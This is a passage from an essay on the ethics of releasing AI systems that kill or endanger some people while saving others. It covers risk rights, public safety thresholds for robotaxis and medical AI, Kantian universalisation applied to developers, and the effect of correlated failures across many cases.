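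A right against all risk would forbid almost everything. People expose others to some chance of harm when they drive to work, cook with gas in a block of flats, or decide as nurses which patients can wait. Bhargava and Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, note that most philosophers would reject a theory of risk if it ruled out ordinary driving. A right against only large risks is more plausible, but it would not protect people from the queue-shortening system, which kills ten people by exposing 100 million to a risk of 1 in 10 million.

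The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson keeps the general right not to be exposed to risk but allows other considerations to override it. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he proposed that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if and only if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, it is acceptable for drivers to endanger one another because each benefits from a system that lets them all drive.

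The scattered version of the triage system passes this test if hospitals offer it to everyone, since each patient's risk falls from 4 to 3 in 10,000. In the concentrated version, the risk for patients with the rare condition rises from 4 to 6, so they seem to have a right against release. But Hansson's test applies to a whole system of risks. If the same hospitals also used software that cut these patients' risk of dying from sepsis by 3 in 10,000, the patients would be better off overall. It is hard to decide how many risks and benefits to count together, because almost everyone benefits from modern medicine as a whole, and counting all of it could excuse nearly any particular danger. The fairness requirement limits such excuses, since patients with the rare condition could welcome the sepsis software and still object that hospitals don't need to make triage more dangerous for them.

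#### Users and bystanders

People can waive a right by consenting. A robotaxi passenger who chooses the ride has accepted the risk if the company has been honest about its record, but a pedestrian has not agreed to any risk. Hospital patients may agree to treatment, but someone with chest pains can hardly search for a hospital where nurses do the triage. A 16-year-old in crisis who chooses to use a chatbot is not giving the kind of consent that would excuse the company.

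Maheshwari and Nyholm think the residents of Chandler were right to complain about power as well as danger. Companies had moved their tests from states such as California to Arizona, where the rules were looser, and no law required them to consult the people who lived there. They hold that imposing a risk is a form of domination when the people exposed depend on someone who can impose it at will and without penalty. On this view, imposing a risk can be wrong even if the risk is small and nobody gets hurt.

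This explains the residents' anger better than crash statistics do. But it is a clearer argument for consultation, licensing and liability than for withholding. A company that could decide whether patients received a life-saving system, without answering to anyone, would have the same kind of power over them.

Bystanders never consented to the risks from human drivers either, so lack of consent alone is not enough to choose between robotaxis and human drivers. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI*, cite research in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed self-driving cars more favourably than regular drivers did. But a favourable opinion is not consent, and it does not bind a pedestrian who objects.

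### The argument against human drivers

Bhargava and Berkey turn the usual complaint around. If machines become clearly safer, they argue, the people who insist on driving will be the ones who wrong others. Their argument applies once self-driving vehicles meet four conditions:

- They are as readily available as ordinary vehicles.
- They cost about the same.
- They serve people's journeys as well and as reliably.
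- They impose less risk of death and injury on others.

Bhargava and Berkey combine these conditions with a principle about risk. Someone who can achieve the same end by two means that are equally available and similar in cost and effectiveness must not choose the one that puts others at significantly higher risk. Bhargava and Berkey would count even a 5% or 10% increase as significant.

Bhargava and Berkey support the principle mainly with the example of drunk driving. They argue that it is wrong because it puts others in more danger when the driver could avoid this without much trouble, by waiting or finding someone sober to drive. Taking a self-driving car would usually be even less trouble. Enjoying driving is no better an excuse than enjoying drinking, and people who enjoy driving could use a racetrack. Bhargava and Berkey would also let governments ban the sale of new human-driven vehicles,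 on grounds similar to those for compulsory vaccination. They would not ban human driving immediately, because many people could not afford to replace their cars.

A motorist cannot use the distinction between doing and allowing harm to justify driving, because driving and taking a self-driving car both put other people at risk. The motorist therefore has a strong reason to choose the safer one. Today's robotaxis do not meet the four conditions, though. Bhargava and Berkey have in mind vehicles that never need human attention and are as easy to obtain as any other car, whereas Waymo offers rides in a limited number of cities.

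A comparison with the average driver doesn't settle what a particular person should do, because a careful driver who switched to a car only slightly safer than average would put others in more danger. But most drivers would say this applies to them. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports a survey of 896 Americans in which the median respondent claimed to be a safer driver than 76% of the population.

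The principle is also incomplete when a machine lowers the risk for some people and raises it for others. A hospital could use the principle to argue for the scattered version of the triage system, but in the concentrated version, nurses are safer for 50,000 patients and the software is safer for the other 950,000.

### How much safer people want machines to be

Most people do not accept machines that are only a little safer than humans. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) surveyed 499 people in China, asking one group about human-driven cars and another about self-driving cars. Each group rated how acceptable it found a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people. Liu, Yang and Xu then compared the levels of risk that equal shares of the two groups accepted, and found that people implicitly wanted self-driving cars to be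 four to five times as safe as human-driven ones.

Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and found an average ratio of 5.5 for deaths. They then asked 120 young Koreans to imagine a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver. These participants accepted its risks about as readily as another group accepted those of a taxi with an average human driver, but reported more fear and dread. None of these samples was nationally representative.

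Shariff and colleagues ran three studies in the United States with 4,566 participants. In the first, they asked 873 people about self-driving cars, and only 11% said they would ride in one that was 10% safer than the average driver. In the third, they asked roughly half of the 1,925 participants about a self-driving car and the rest about a human driver. On average, those asked about the car wanted it to be safer than 79% of drivers before they would ride in it, while those asked about the human driver wanted that driver to be safer than 68%.

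Later British research used a stricter benchmark than the average driver, a "competent and careful" one. Suraci reports in *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* that, in a representative sample of 1,000 people surveyed in December 2024, 36.8% would use a vehicle that was as safe as such a driver, 56.5% one that was slightly safer, and about three-quarters one that was much safer. Experience has not obviously made people more comfortable. Zhang and Steinbach's surveys for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety found that American drivers became less comfortable with fully automated robotaxis between 2019 and 2025.

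### Bias or reasonable caution?

Shariff and colleagues attribute the demand for very safe machines to two biases, overconfidence in one's own driving and a general aversion to algorithms. In their third study, they told half the participants that most people overrate themselves. Those participants then rated their own driving about 12 percentile points lower and demanded less of human drivers, but not detectably less of machines. Overconfidence therefore seems to explain less of the demand than one might first think.

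Betrayal aversion is a particular dislike of harm from things that are supposed to protect us. In one experiment, people preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. If the two kinds of failure are equally serious, those people accepted 100 extra failures of protection to avoid one harm from the vaccine.

This preference closely resembles the deontologist's distinction between doing and allowing harm, so calling it a bias only because it increases total harm assumes that the distinction is mistaken. But constraints on doing harm normally protect people from being sacrificed for the benefit of others. Someone deciding whether to take a vaccine bears both the risk from the vaccine and the risk from the disease, and gains nothing by choosing the larger risk because it comes from the disease. Each patient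 faces a similar choice with the scattered triage system, so it is hard to justify demanding a very large safety margin there.

A more basic limitation of the surveys is that people say they want far less risk than they live with. Half of the Korean participants would accept human driving only if it killed no more than about 1 person in 100,000 a year, but the actual rate was 8.5. By that standard, human drivers should not be on the road either. Many of the questions were also about whether respondents would ride in the car themselves. People may refuse a ride for any reason, so their refusal alone doesn't justify preventing others from riding.

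There are still good reasons to require a machine to be safer than an average driver. Early evidence may overstate its safety, and a stricter standard allows for that error. And if careful drivers crash half as often as average, the machine must do the same before they can switch to it without increasing the danger to others.

The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops with 84 people in Britain. Most participants rejected the average driver as a benchmark. They were more willing to accept "careful and competent" once they understood that it meant better than average. The government has proposed the "careful and competent" standard and argues that a higher one would delay the safety benefits.

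These reasons make a margin of about two reasonable, but they do not clearly support a margin of four or five. By the insurance institute's figures, Waymo's cars were about 3.2 times as safe as human drivers counting all crashes, and about 5.3 times as safe counting only crashes with injuries. A regulator who required a fivefold improvement on both measures would have kept the cars off the road.

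#### Lower standards in medicine

Mainz and colleagues argue that hospitals sometimes have reason to accept a medical AI system that is less accurate than the best doctors reasonably available. One reason is speed. They imagine 100 patients whom doctors assess for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors get 90 right, miss 5 cases and raise 5 false alarms. The 5 missed patients die, and so do 10 others whom the doctors diagnose too late. An AI system gets only 80 right, missing 10 cases and raising 10 false alarms, but it gives its answer hours earlier. Its 10 missed patients die and the rest survive, so there are 10 deaths instead of 15. False alarms matter less because the treatment, antibiotics and fluids, is fairly safe for an individual patient.

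This is a good argument against judging a system by accuracy alone, but it does not really lower the standard of safety, since fewer patients die. The other reason, cost, does lower the standard for the patients concerned. If cheaper software misses a few more cancers and the hospital spends the savings on broken ankles, some people die so that others can walk more comfortably. Mainz and colleagues accept that many non-consequentialists would forbid this. The cost argument is stronger when the savings go to patients with conditions at least as serious.

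Patients and medical staff often lean the other way. In *Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish interview study, participants were much more forgiving of radiologists who missed a cancer than of AI systems that did. Two of them explained that a system could repeat the same mistake on a large scale. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, 30.3% of the Australian dermatologists surveyed wanted AI to match the best-performing dermatologist before anyone used it to support diagnosis.

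On the first day a Danish radiology department used an AI system to diagnose knee arthritis, the system misdiagnosed its first patient. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, then asked staff what error rates they would accept from humans and from AI. The 44 people in the analysis accepted an average of 11.3% from humans and 6.8% from AI. In earlier tests, the system had been wrong 13% of the time and human readers between 10% and 14%. If the department had enforced its staff's limit for AI, it would have given the work back to people who made about as many mistakes.

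## Universalisability: could everyone act on the deployer's rule?

The Danish radiology staff would tolerate fewer errors from software than from one another. One way to challenge this double standard is to ask what would happen if every department applied the staff's 6.8% error limit for software to all its readers, human and machine. Departments might then have no readers left for their X-rays.

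The German philosopher Immanuel Kant made a question of this kind the test of every action. According to his formula of universal law, people should act only on a maxim that they could at the same time will as a law for everyone. A maxim is the rule a person acts on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, a full maxim includes what the person will do, in what circumstances, and for what purpose. The test then has four steps:

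1. State the maxim.
2. Imagine a world in which everyone acts on it in those circumstances, as if by a law of nature.
3. Ask whether the maxim is even conceivable in that world.
4. If it is, ask whether a rational person could will to act on it there.

Kant's best-known example is a man who borrows money on a promise to repay it that he does not intend to keep. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises and he could not borrow. His maxim fails at the third step, a failure philosophers call a contradiction in conception. He therefore has a perfect duty, one that allows no exceptions, not to act on the maxim.

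A maxim of never helping anyone passes the third step, because a world without help is conceivable. It fails the fourth, because everyone has purposes they cannot achieve alone. This failure is a contradiction in the will, and it produces an imperfect duty to help others sometimes and to some extent.

John Stuart Mill thought that Kant had found no contradiction in everyone adopting an immoral rule, and had shown only that nobody would choose the consequences, which is a utilitarian argument. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, answers Mill by locating the contradiction in the agent's purpose. Kant's borrower wants cash and plans to get it with a false promise, but he also wills a world in which that promise would get him nothing. Korsgaard tests an act by imagining it as everyone's standard method of achieving its purpose. This exposes acts that work only because most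 people do not do them.

### Three maxims for a developer

A developer might adopt the maxim of releasing any system with a positive aggregate benefit, in order to do good. This maxim involves no contradiction in conception, because every developer could follow it and still achieve that purpose.

The fourth step is harder. The triage system puts patients with the rare condition at greater risk, so they have reason to reject it, because people must stay alive to pursue almost any purpose. But the system makes ordinary patients safer, so they have the same kind of reason to reject withholding it. Kant wanted every rational person to reach the same answer, whatever their health. The maxim therefore does not clearly fail the test, but the test does not show that adding up lives is the right way to decide either.

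Now suppose two developers finish triage systems on the same day, and each discovers the fault that affects patients with the rare condition. Each could spend another month on the software so that it excludes those patients and leaves them to nurses. One developer skips the month to be first to market.

A developer that skips the work needed to protect patients gains a month's lead only if its rival does that work, just as a false promise works only because other people keep theirs. If both developers skip the work, neither gains a lead, so on Korsgaard's reading the maxim fails at the third step.

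But the developer could describe its purpose as selling software, which both companies could still do if they skipped the month. It could also adopt a defensive maxim of skipping the month only if its rival does, to avoid falling behind. Everyone could act on that maxim without defeating its purpose. Korsgaard concedes that Kant's theory is least helpful when other people have already introduced evil into the situation, and a developer in a race will usually believe that its rivals have done so.

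The fourth step still counts against these versions. The developer's managers could fall ill too, and they can hardly will a world in which companies omit cheap protections whenever that is profitable. But failure at the fourth step normally produces only an imperfect duty, and a duty to protect patients "sometimes and to some extent" seems too weak when the deaths are so easy to avoid. Korsgaard makes a similar objection to Paul Dietrichson's use of the fourth step to condemn a maxim of killing underweight newborns, because the duty not to kill a child doesn't let parents choose when to follow it.

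#### Withholding anything that harms anyone

A cautious developer might instead withhold anything it knows will harm someone, to protect people from harm. It would need a reason to apply this rule only to AI, since a death caused by software is no worse for the victim than one caused by a drug. If every maker of every product followed the rule, there would be no vaccines, because a few people have severe allergic reactions to them, and no anaesthetics, cars or ambulances. Hospitals could not use nurses for triage, because they know nurses will miss some dangerous conditions.

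Far more people would die in that world, so the maxim defeats its own purpose and fails at the third step. The result changes if the developer's purpose is to avoid being the one who causes harm. Everyone could achieve that purpose in a world without medicines. The maxim would then fail only at the fourth step, because people need medicine and transport to pursue their other purposes. The developer would have a duty to release some beneficial products, but not necessarily this one.

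The developer's maxim is easier to universalise if it is narrower, so that the developer withholds a system only from groups that it makes less safe, in order to protect them. Doctors already treat many medicines this way. They prescribe penicillin, but give allergic patients something else. But even this maxim might rule out ordinary cars, if pedestrians count as a group and safety is measured against a world without cars.

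### Which description counts?

The results above change with small differences in the maxim's wording. In 1958 the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued that Kant's rule was "useless without stipulations as to what shall count" as a relevant description of the act. A developer could describe the same release as saving 100 lives, killing 10 patients or selling software in June. It could also add so many details that the maxim fitted only one company on one day, and everyone it applied to could then act on it without difficulty.

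Onora O'Neill quotes this passage from Anscombe in *Acting on Principle* and defends Kant against it. She points out that critics often accuse his ethics both of prescribing nothing definite and of prescribing too rigidly, although the two charges cannot both be true. She agrees with Anscombe that descriptions are central to action, but thinks principles guide action through the descriptions they contain.

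If that is right, the description to test is the one that actually guided the decision. Asking what would have changed the developer's mind rules out many convenient descriptions. For example, a developer that would have added the exclusion if it had no rival has to include the rival in its maxim, and it can't include the release date if it would have done the same a week later.

A company may have no single reason for a release. An engineer may want to save patients, while a sales director wants to beat a competitor, and the board may approve a document that mentions only the patients. Each could honestly state a different maxim for the same release.

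### People as more than means

Kant's formula of humanity depends less on wording. It requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. "Humanity" here means the capacities that let people set and pursue ends, and those capacities limit what others may do in pursuit of their own ends. The formula does not forbid using people, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. A passenger uses a taxi driver for transport, but in a way the driver could agree to, by paying the agreed fare.

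Deception is the clearest violation. If a developer hides a known failure from hospitals to sell them the system, it uses them without giving them a chance to accept or refuse. A developer that releases a system partly to study its mistakes also uses the patients harmed by those mistakes. It might be able to justify that to patients who knew about the risk and could choose a nurse instead, but not to patients who did not know about it.

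The developer that skips the month fails to treat the patients with the rare condition as ends, because it treats their lives as less important than a month's lead. It does not, strictly, use them as a means, since its plan would work just as well if none of them came to hospital. But failing to treat them as ends is enough to violate the formula, even if the developer words its maxim well enough to pass the universal law test. Korsgaard thinks the formula also handles killing out of hatred or revenge more easily than that test does, because such killers may get what they want even in a world where everyone kills for the same reason.

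The formula is much less definite about the scattered version of the triage example. The system does not use the 50 patients it kills, and everyone's risk falls, so a well-informed patient could agree to it. In the concentrated version, a patient with the rare condition would have good reason to refuse. If the hospital could not exclude that group, it would have to choose between 10 patients whom the system endangers and 110 whom it saves. Respecting each of them as a person does not settle whether the hospital should compare their numbers.

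### Three routes back to consequences

Kant rejected consequences as the basis of duty, but several later philosophers began with universal rules and ended close to consequentialism.

The British philosopher R. M. Hare thought that anyone who makes a moral judgement must be willing to apply it to every exactly similar case, including imaginary cases where they are in someone else's position. In *Moral Thinking* (1981) he argued that people who fully imagine another person's situation will come to care about what happens in it as strongly as that person does. They must then weigh everyone's preferences as if they held all those preferences themselves.

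In the concentrated version of the triage example, the system would save a chooser who occupied every patient's position in turn 110 times and kill them 10 times. If each life matters equally, the chooser would release the system for the same reason a consequentialist would, which is that it saves 100 more lives than it takes. Contractualists object that this argument treats a conflict between people as if it were a conflict within one person.

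Someone might resist Hare's argument by insisting that no machine should ever kill a patient, even if they would be one of the 110 themselves. Hare called people who held to such an ideal fanatics, and in *Freedom and Reason* (1963) he accepted that his argument could not refute them. He later held that their preference counts according to its strength, like anyone else's, so other people's preferences will normally outweigh it.

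#### Parfit's argument

Derek Parfit proposed a different revision in *On What Matters* (2011), according to which everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will. This tests a principle by what every person could will, rather than by what one agent could.

Parfit argued that some principles would make things go best if everyone accepted them, which gives each person a strong impartial reason to choose them. Some people would be worse off under those principles, so they also have a personal reason to choose differently. But Parfit thought these personal reasons are never decisive. For example, a person could rationally give up their life to save several strangers, though they could also rationally refuse. Everyone could therefore rationally choose the best principles. Not everyone could rationally choose a worse set, because the people who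 lost out under it would have both personal and impartial reasons to object. Parfit concluded that Kant's approach, properly revised, leads to a form of rule consequentialism, the view that people should follow the rules whose general acceptance has the best results.

On this view, a principle of excluding the rare-condition patients from the triage system would be better than one of releasing any system with a positive total, because it saves more lives and every group can welcome it. The case is harder if hospitals cannot identify those patients in time. Each of them would then have to accept an extra risk of 2 in 10,000 so that the system could save 100 lives a year. Parfit would say that they could rationally accept this risk. A contractualist like Scanlon asks instead whether they could reasonably reject it, and the same patient might be able to do both.

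#### Lyons on "What if everyone did that?"

The American philosopher David Lyons argued that utilitarians gain nothing by universalising. Suppose 20 developers can report their systems' failures to a shared database, which hospitals use to protect patients. The database works if at least 15 developers contribute. One developer that stays out saves money and harms nobody, but if all 20 stayed out, the database would be useless. Asking "What if everyone did that?" seems to show why staying out is wrong.

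In *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965), Lyons argued that this result depends on an incomplete description of the developer's act. Described more fully, the developer stays out while at least 15 others contribute. If everyone stayed out only under that condition, no more than five would do so and the database would still work. Once the description includes everything that affects the outcome, including how other people behave, asking what would happen if everyone did the same gives the same answer as asking about the single act.

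Lyons's argument concerns tests that add up the consequences of everyone doing the same. It does not apply to a rule consequentialist who wants a simple rule that everyone can learn, such as "always report failures". It also does not make staying out fair, because five developers would still save money at the expense of the other 15.

### Kantian replies

In *Consistency in action* (1990), O'Neill objects that Hare's theory, Marcus Singer's version of the question "What if everyone did that?", and rule utilitarianism all make morality depend on what people happen to want. She argues that under any of these tests, a large enough change in people's desires could make any type of act acceptable.

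Public feeling can affect what Hare's chooser must do, but it plays no part in Kant's test. Some survey participants felt dread about much safer self-driving cars. If that dread were strong enough, Hare's chooser would have to withhold cars that would save thousands of lives. If the public became indifferent to the fate of some unpopular group, the chooser would at least lose one reason to protect it.

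O'Neill's entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) distinguishes what people can will for everyone from what they do or would will. This answers Hare well but Parfit less well, because Parfit's argument also rests on what people could rationally will, not on their desires. The disagreement with Parfit is about whether good consequences can give people reasons to will a principle.

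A Kantian can answer the database problem by returning to the developer's purpose, which is to save the cost of reporting. Staying out cannot be everyone's standard way of saving that cost, because the database would fail if all 20 developers tried it. Adding "while at least 15 others contribute" to the maxim makes the developer's dependence on the others explicit. Lyons could reply that all 20 might hold this conditional policy, even though only five could act on it at once. Whether the maxim passes then depends on whether a universal law requires everyone to act on a policy or only to hold it.

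O'Neill also has an answer to the worry that Kant's test cannot deal with violence. In *Towards Justice and Virtue* (1996) she argued that not everyone could adopt a principle of injuring others, because acting on it would leave some victims unable to do the same. People can reject that principle without promising that nobody will ever get hurt, so a hospital could use a triage system that makes mistakes, provided it did not accept injuries it could reasonably avoid. This would rule out skipping the month to be first to market, but would allow the scattered system. However, "reasonably avoid" leaves a good deal to judgement, and O'Neill accepts in her encyclopedia entry that philosophers still disagree about whether Kant's approach can produce specific duties at all.

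### Do people reason this way?

Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, tested whether ordinary people use this kind of reasoning. They studied "threshold problems", in which an act harms nobody if a few people do it but harms everyone if many do. The database is a threshold problem.

They also changed the usual question. If everyone became a dentist, society would collapse, yet it is not wrong to be a dentist. The better question is what would happen if everyone felt free to do it, since most people do not want to be dentists. Their model therefore compares total welfare if nobody acts, U(0), with total welfare if everyone who is interested acts, U(nᵢ):

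P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(nᵢ)) + β))

τ measures how strongly the difference in welfare affects people's judgements, and β is any general tendency to approve or disapprove. If the interested people would do serious damage by acting together, U(nᵢ) falls below U(0) and the chance that someone finds the act acceptable drops.

In the main experiment, about 600 participants read about John, one of 20 people on holiday by a lake. He wants to use a powerful new fishing hook. If fewer than three people use it, nothing bad happens, but if more than seven do, the fish population will collapse. In one version, none of the other 19 wants the hook. In the other, they all want it but have decided not to use it. Either way, John knows he will be the only user, so using the hook will do no damage. Yet 76% found it acceptable for him to use the hook when nobody else wanted it, and only 44% when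 everyone did.

Levine and colleagues ran another version in case participants had thought that the others' restraint created a social rule against the hook. In this version, all the others would have liked to use the hook but had a personal commitment to traditional fishing. When the hook could destroy the fish population, 51% of participants approved of John's using it, compared with 93% when it could not. A social rule alone would not explain the gap, because the others behaved the same way in both cases.

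Another experiment bears on the dispute between Kantians and utilitarians. John now runs tour boats and wants to use a new motor oil. If many people used it, the oil would kill the fish but would not hurt his business. His plan would still work if everyone used the oil, so Korsgaard's test would find no contradiction in conception. Yet about 71% of participants approved when others' interest in the oil was low, and only about 42% when it was high. They seem to have considered everyone's welfare, as a rule utilitarian or a contractualist would, and not just whether John's plan would defeat itself.

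Many people did not universalise. When each participant judged six levels of interest, 55% always approved of John's using the hook and 18% never did. The other 27% changed their answers, mostly around the point where the fish would begin to suffer. Children aged 4 to 11 showed a similar but weaker pattern in stories such as one about taking stones from a path. They were more likely to allow taking a stone when no other child wanted one, though about four in five of those who heard both versions gave the same answer each time. The experiments with adults excluded many people who failed comprehension questions, including half of the 700 in the study with six levels.

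These findings fit the database case better than the triage example. If 20 developers each released a triage system that caused 10 avoidable deaths a year, each would be responsible for 10 of the 200, and anyone could see that harm without imagining what the other 19 might do. Levine and colleagues leave open whether people universalise in cases like that. They also leave open how people choose the rule, which is Anscombe's problem again, since John's act fits "everybody may use the hook" as well as "everybody named John may use the hook". Some participants evidently did not choose the description "use the hook when nobody else will", which would have made John's act harmless, but this does not show that Lyons was wrong to include that condition.

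### Testing the machine's own maxims

Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, asks whether an AI system, rather than a person or company, could apply the formula of universal law to its own actions. Sanwoolu accepts that AI systems are not the rational agents Kant wrote for, who choose their own principles freely, and that they do not deserve moral praise or blame, but argues that a system could still form maxims, test them and act within the results. Similarly, a child can tell the truth because a parent insists on it, without yet understanding why honesty matters.

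*AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative* discusses an earlier proposal of this kind by Tae Wan Kim, John Hooker and Thomas Donaldson, who wanted to program machines, possibly including self-driving cars, with principles of universalisation and autonomy in a formal logic of obligation. Sanwoolu is mainly concerned with how a system would form a suitable maxim. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy had argued that Kant's test cannot identify which facts matter. For example, causing someone pain is usually wrong, but it may not be if the pain is a lawful punishment, and it is wrong again if the conviction was unjust.

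People use judgement to notice such facts and revise their maxims. Sanwoolu thinks transformers, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, have a mechanism that does the same. They weigh the parts of a text against one another, which helps them distinguish the two meanings of "lies" in "speak no lies" and "he lies down". Developers could then train a system on examples of people forming and testing maxims. A medical system might start with the maxim of recommending a drug that treats the patient without harming them, and check the patient's other conditions before deciding which drugs qualify.

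Moving from language to morality is a large step, because a system that can work out what a word means may still miss the fact that matters in a moral decision. Sanwoolu's own example shows the difficulty. She told Google's Gemini that a man named Harry had baked bread in an inefficient oven, and asked for his maxim. Gemini first produced a maxim about wasting energy, which failed the test. When she asked for alternatives, its answer included a maxim based on Harry being unable to afford a better oven, which it described as passing or failing depending on its framing. Another, in which Harry used the oven just once while working towards something more sustainable, was likely to pass.

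Sanwoolu sees these answers as a sign that the system can simulate sensitivity to context, but notes that it relied on consequences where a Kantian would look for a contradiction in the will. She also accepts that the universal law test is hard to apply consistently, and that a system might face a dilemma in which every available maxim fails. Its designers would have to decide in advance what it should do in such cases.

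For a triage system, a suitable maxim might be to rank patients by urgency so that doctors see the sickest first. The system could also follow a rule to refer patients to a nurse when their records show a condition it assesses badly. That rule would protect the patients with the rare condition in the concentrated version, but not the 50 patients in the scattered version, because nothing in their records distinguishes them. They die because the system misjudges how ill they are, which it can do while acting on a maxim that everyone could follow.

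The developer therefore cannot justify a release just by showing that the system's maxims pass the test. It must also examine its own maxim in releasing the system, including what it knew about the failures and what preventing them would have required. If the system is not a moral agent, as Sanwoolu holds, the developer cannot shift the blame for those failures to it.

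## One rule applied to millions of cases

A developer who decides how software responds to one case sets a policy for every case like it. Kant proposed testing a maxim by imagining everyone acting on it, and with software much of this actually happens. Two nurses might assess the same patient with chest pains differently, but a triage system gives the same ranking to every patient with the same recorded answers, in every hospital that uses it. Even a chatbot that varies its wording at random draws its replies to a given message from the same set of probabilities, whoever sends it.

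### Thoma's rescue case

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma argues that this affects how much risk the software should take. In her main example, an automated rescue centre can send a team to only one of two accidents. At Accident 1, the team will certainly save one person. At Accident 2, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody.

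Going to Accident 2 saves 1.5 people on average, so a risk-neutral centre, which considers only the average, would send the team there. Thoma thinks many people would choose Accident 1 even with time to reflect, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. She finds this even clearer if the chance of saving the three is only 34%. The average is then 1.02, so a risk-neutral centre would still have to send the team to Accident 2.

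Someone who prefers a guaranteed £100 to a 50% chance of £300 may need the first £100 more than the next £200. That explanation doesn't work for the rescue, because the third life saved is worth as much as the first, so a person who chooses Accident 1 is being cautious about the risk itself.

Now suppose a designer must set one rule for 100 such rescues with independent results. Always choosing Accident 1 saves 100 people. Always choosing Accident 2 saves 150 on average, and saves fewer than 100 only if the team succeeds 33 times or fewer. Thoma puts the chance of that below 0.5%, and it is actually about 0.04%. She concludes that the cautious rule, though reasonable for one rescue, is unreasonable for 100.

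Thoma's second case concerns a self-driving car approaching someone who is stumbling at the roadside. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing this person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. The expected number of deaths is 0.003 if it stays and 0.002 if it changes lanes. She thinks a human driver could reasonably stay in lane to avoid any chance of killing two people. But over 100,000 independent cases, staying in lane kills about 300 people and changing lanes kills about 200. The chance that changing lanes kills more than 250 is about 0.7%.

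The argument requires more repetitions when the gamble's advantage is smaller. With a 34% chance of success, 100 gambles save 102 people on average, but they save fewer than 100 about 46% of the time. The chance of doing worse than the cautious rule falls below 0.5% only after more than 30,000 independent gambles. A triage system with a million patients a year easily reaches that scale. If deaths in the triage example are independent and the system's true average is 300 a year, the chance of 400 or more in a given year is less than one in a million.

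### The user's risk or the designer's

Few human drivers face Thoma's lane-changing decision more than once, but the designer of a self-driving car makes it for the whole fleet. Thoma's "moral proxy problem" is the question of whom the software acts for. If a car acts for its owner, it should take the risks a reasonable owner would take, perhaps through a setting the owner can adjust. If it acts for a designer or regulator, it should be risk-neutral.

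Thoma thinks both answers have drawbacks. Following cautious owners' preferences almost certainly leads to more deaths. Overriding those preferences lets companies or governments settle a matter on which reasonable people disagree, and owners may have to accept behavior from their own car that seems reckless to them. She also doubts that designers and users can simply share responsibility. It seems unfair to blame a designer for deaths that result from users' caution, or a user for a gamble that makes sense only across a whole fleet.

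Apart from caution, people may also prefer Accident 1 because the team can give the person there certain survival instead of certain death, while each of the three people at Accident 2 gains only a 50% chance of survival. An ex ante contractualist who counts only the strongest complaint would go to Accident 1 for that reason, and repeating the choice 100 times would not weaken that reason.

But a designer writes the rule before the accidents happen. Someone who is equally likely to be any of the four victims has a 25% chance of survival if the team always goes to Accident 1, and 37.5% if it always goes to Accident 2. At that stage everyone has reason to prefer the gamble of going to Accident 2, even for a single rescue. This supports Thoma's conclusion about designers without relying on a large number of cases.

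### When failures happen together

Thoma states that her figures assume the rescues are independent. Suppose instead that all 100 rescues depend on one flood map, which is either right for all of them or wrong for all. The gamble then saves 300 people or nobody, each with a probability of 50%. It still saves 150 on average, so a risk-neutral designer would still choose it. But Thoma's reason for being risk-neutral was that the designer would almost certainly do better than the cautious rule, and that is no longer true. The designer now faces the same choice as the single rescuer, with 100 times as many lives at stake.

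A much weaker connection between the rescues is enough to damage the argument. If n rescues each succeed with probability p, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the variance of the number of successes is

n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

For 100 independent rescues, this gives a standard deviation of 5 successes. If the correlation ρ is only 0.1, the standard deviation rises to about 16.5, and the chance of saving fewer than 100 people rises from 0.04% to roughly 16%. Adding more rescues barely helps, because the correlated part of the variance grows with the square of their number. With a million rescues, the gamble would still have about a 15% chance of doing worse than the cautious rule.

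Software failures often share a cause, such as the flood map. During the San Francisco power cut, for example, Waymo cars stopped across the city at the same time. A faulty update could make the triage system misread every patient's blood pressure on the same morning, whereas a country's nurses would not all make that mistake at once.

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an update that kills 5,000 patients before anyone stops it. This adds an average of 50 deaths a year, so the system still saves a net 50 lives a year on average. But there is a 90% chance that a decade passes without such an update, in which case the hospitals would see about 1,000 lives saved and no sign of the danger. The rule of three also assumes independent trials, and for this kind of failure a year counts as roughly one trial, however many patients the hospitals treat. Ten years without such an update would therefore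 rule out only an annual probability above about 26%.

A consequentialist can count those 50 deaths against the system and still release it. Someone who thinks a disaster is worse than the same number of deaths spread over a century has a further reason to withhold it. But failures with a common cause are easier to notice. Hospitals would see 5,000 deaths in a few days and could stop the system, whereas nurses' separate mistakes may never form a pattern that anyone can correct.

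### The same person, rejected everywhere

Correlation also matters when one person encounters the same system repeatedly. Suppose ten employers each have a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a qualified applicant. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If they all use the same model and get the same answer from it, the chance is one in ten.

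For 100,000 qualified people who each apply to all ten employers, the results would be:

| Outcome | Independent decisions | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections in total | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| People wrongly rejected at least once | about 65,000 | 10,000 |
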